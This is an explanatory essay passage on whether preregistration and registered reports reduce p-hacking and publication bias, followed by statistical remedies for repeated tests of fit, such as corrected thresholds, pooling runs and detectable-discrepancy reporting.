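The evidence that preregistration reduces p-hacking is mixed. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and their colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. The results of preregistered trials had much the same distribution as those of other trials, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. This makes sense, because a registration that doesn't specify the analysis leaves most researcher degrees of freedom open. But the researchers who write complete plans may also be more careful, so the plans may not explain all of the difference.

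In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. Their effects were not reliably smaller either.

One likely reason is that researchers depart from their plans without saying so. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues, 2025) found that most departures in preregistered meta-analyses were undisclosed, with a median of eight. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* reports that, in studies of electrical brain responses, the criteria in the published papers matched an average of 60% of what the researchers had registered. Peter Clayson, who worked on that comparison, blames lack of time more than dishonesty.

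A departure from the plan can be sensible, for example if a measuring device fails. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) accepts this, but points out that readers who don't check the plan will assume that the researchers followed it. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper’s Philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) argues that if departures are allowed, preregistration doesn't make it easier to judge how severe a test was. This is partly right, because changing the plan after seeing the data brings back the problem of forking paths. But a reader with access to the plan can ask for the result of the original analysis, which is impossible without a plan.

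Preregistration also doesn't stop a researcher from repeating the whole experiment. McCloskey and Michaillat note that someone could register a separate plan for each attempt and publish only the successful one, with its plan attached. Readers would have to search the register to find the other plans.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and promises to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers therefore have much less reason to hide a failure. Reviewers later check the finished paper against the plan, which makes undisclosed departures easier to detect.

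Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Registered reports may attract riskier hypotheses, because guaranteed publication helps a researcher who expects a null result more than one who is confident of success. This could explain much of the low rate of positive results in registered reports, but it can't explain the 96% rate in ordinary papers. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and every study had 80% power, honest reporting would produce 80% positive results. Reaching 96% without selection would require almost every hypothesis to be true and almost every study to have power above 95%, which is hard to believe given how many published findings fail to replicate.

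In a newer comparison, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science, where they could find only ten registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 70% of these and in 86% of 59 ordinary articles from the same journals and years. They report p = 0.095, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.19. When all hypotheses were counted, the figures were 54% and 79% (p < 0.001). But the 41 hypotheses in the registered reports came from only ten papers and are not all independent, so the second comparison is probably weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

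Registered reports seem to be at least as good as other studies. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which reviewers rated them above comparison articles on 19 criteria. However, the Center promotes the format. The study was also observational, so better researchers may have chosen registered reports.

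### Remedies for tests of fit

In a test of fit, the largest p-value from k runs of a true theory is at most x with probability x^k, so a reader who knows k can require the largest p-value to exceed 0.05^(1/k). This threshold is 0.22 for two runs, 0.55 for five and 0.74 for ten. A true theory will still fail 5% of the time, but a false one can no longer pass just because one run in ten gave a p-value of 0.06.

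Pooling the runs is usually better. The table shows how often each method rejects the theory that a coin is fair when the coin lands heads 45% of the time.

| Runs | Best p-value, ordinary 5% level | Best p-value, corrected threshold | All runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 tosses | 2.8% | 18% | 29% |
| 10 of 100 tosses | under 0.01% | 18% | 89% |
| 10 of 1,000 tosses | 30% | 98% | almost 100% |

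Pooling assumes that every run measures the same thing, so the experimenter should also report each result separately to let readers see whether the runs agree. The FDA has a stricter rule for drug batches. If some results fail, others pass, and all are within the method's known variability, it tells companies to treat the average as a failure even when the average is acceptable.

The experimenter also needs to fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, someone who believes the theory can add runs until the pooled result passes, even if they report every run. E-values don't prevent this, because they limit how often a true theory fails, not how often a false one passes. A confidence sequence does help, because it gives a range of values for the chance of heads that remains valid at every sample size. An experimenter who stops early is left with a wide range, which shows how little the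 data have ruled out.

When a theory passes a test, the report should also state how large a discrepancy the study could have detected. For a test of whether a coin is fair, at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest such discrepancy is about 1.4/√n, where n is the number of tosses. That is 14 percentage points with 100 tosses, 4.4 with 1,000, and 1.4 with 10,000. By the same calculation, Mendel's count of 7,324 seeds could detect a departure of about 1.4 points from the predicted 75%. His tests of the 2:1 ratio with 100 plants could reliably detect only departures of about 13 points or more, while Fisher's correction changed the expected share by less than 4 points.

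An experimenter can also reverse the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the coin is biased by at least five points and a small p-value supports the theory that it is nearly fair. A fair coin needs about 860 tosses to have an 80% chance of passing this test. A study can no longer pass just because it has too few tosses to detect a bias, but a coin biased by exactly five points still has up to a 5% chance of passing each run, so the reader still needs to know how many runs there were.
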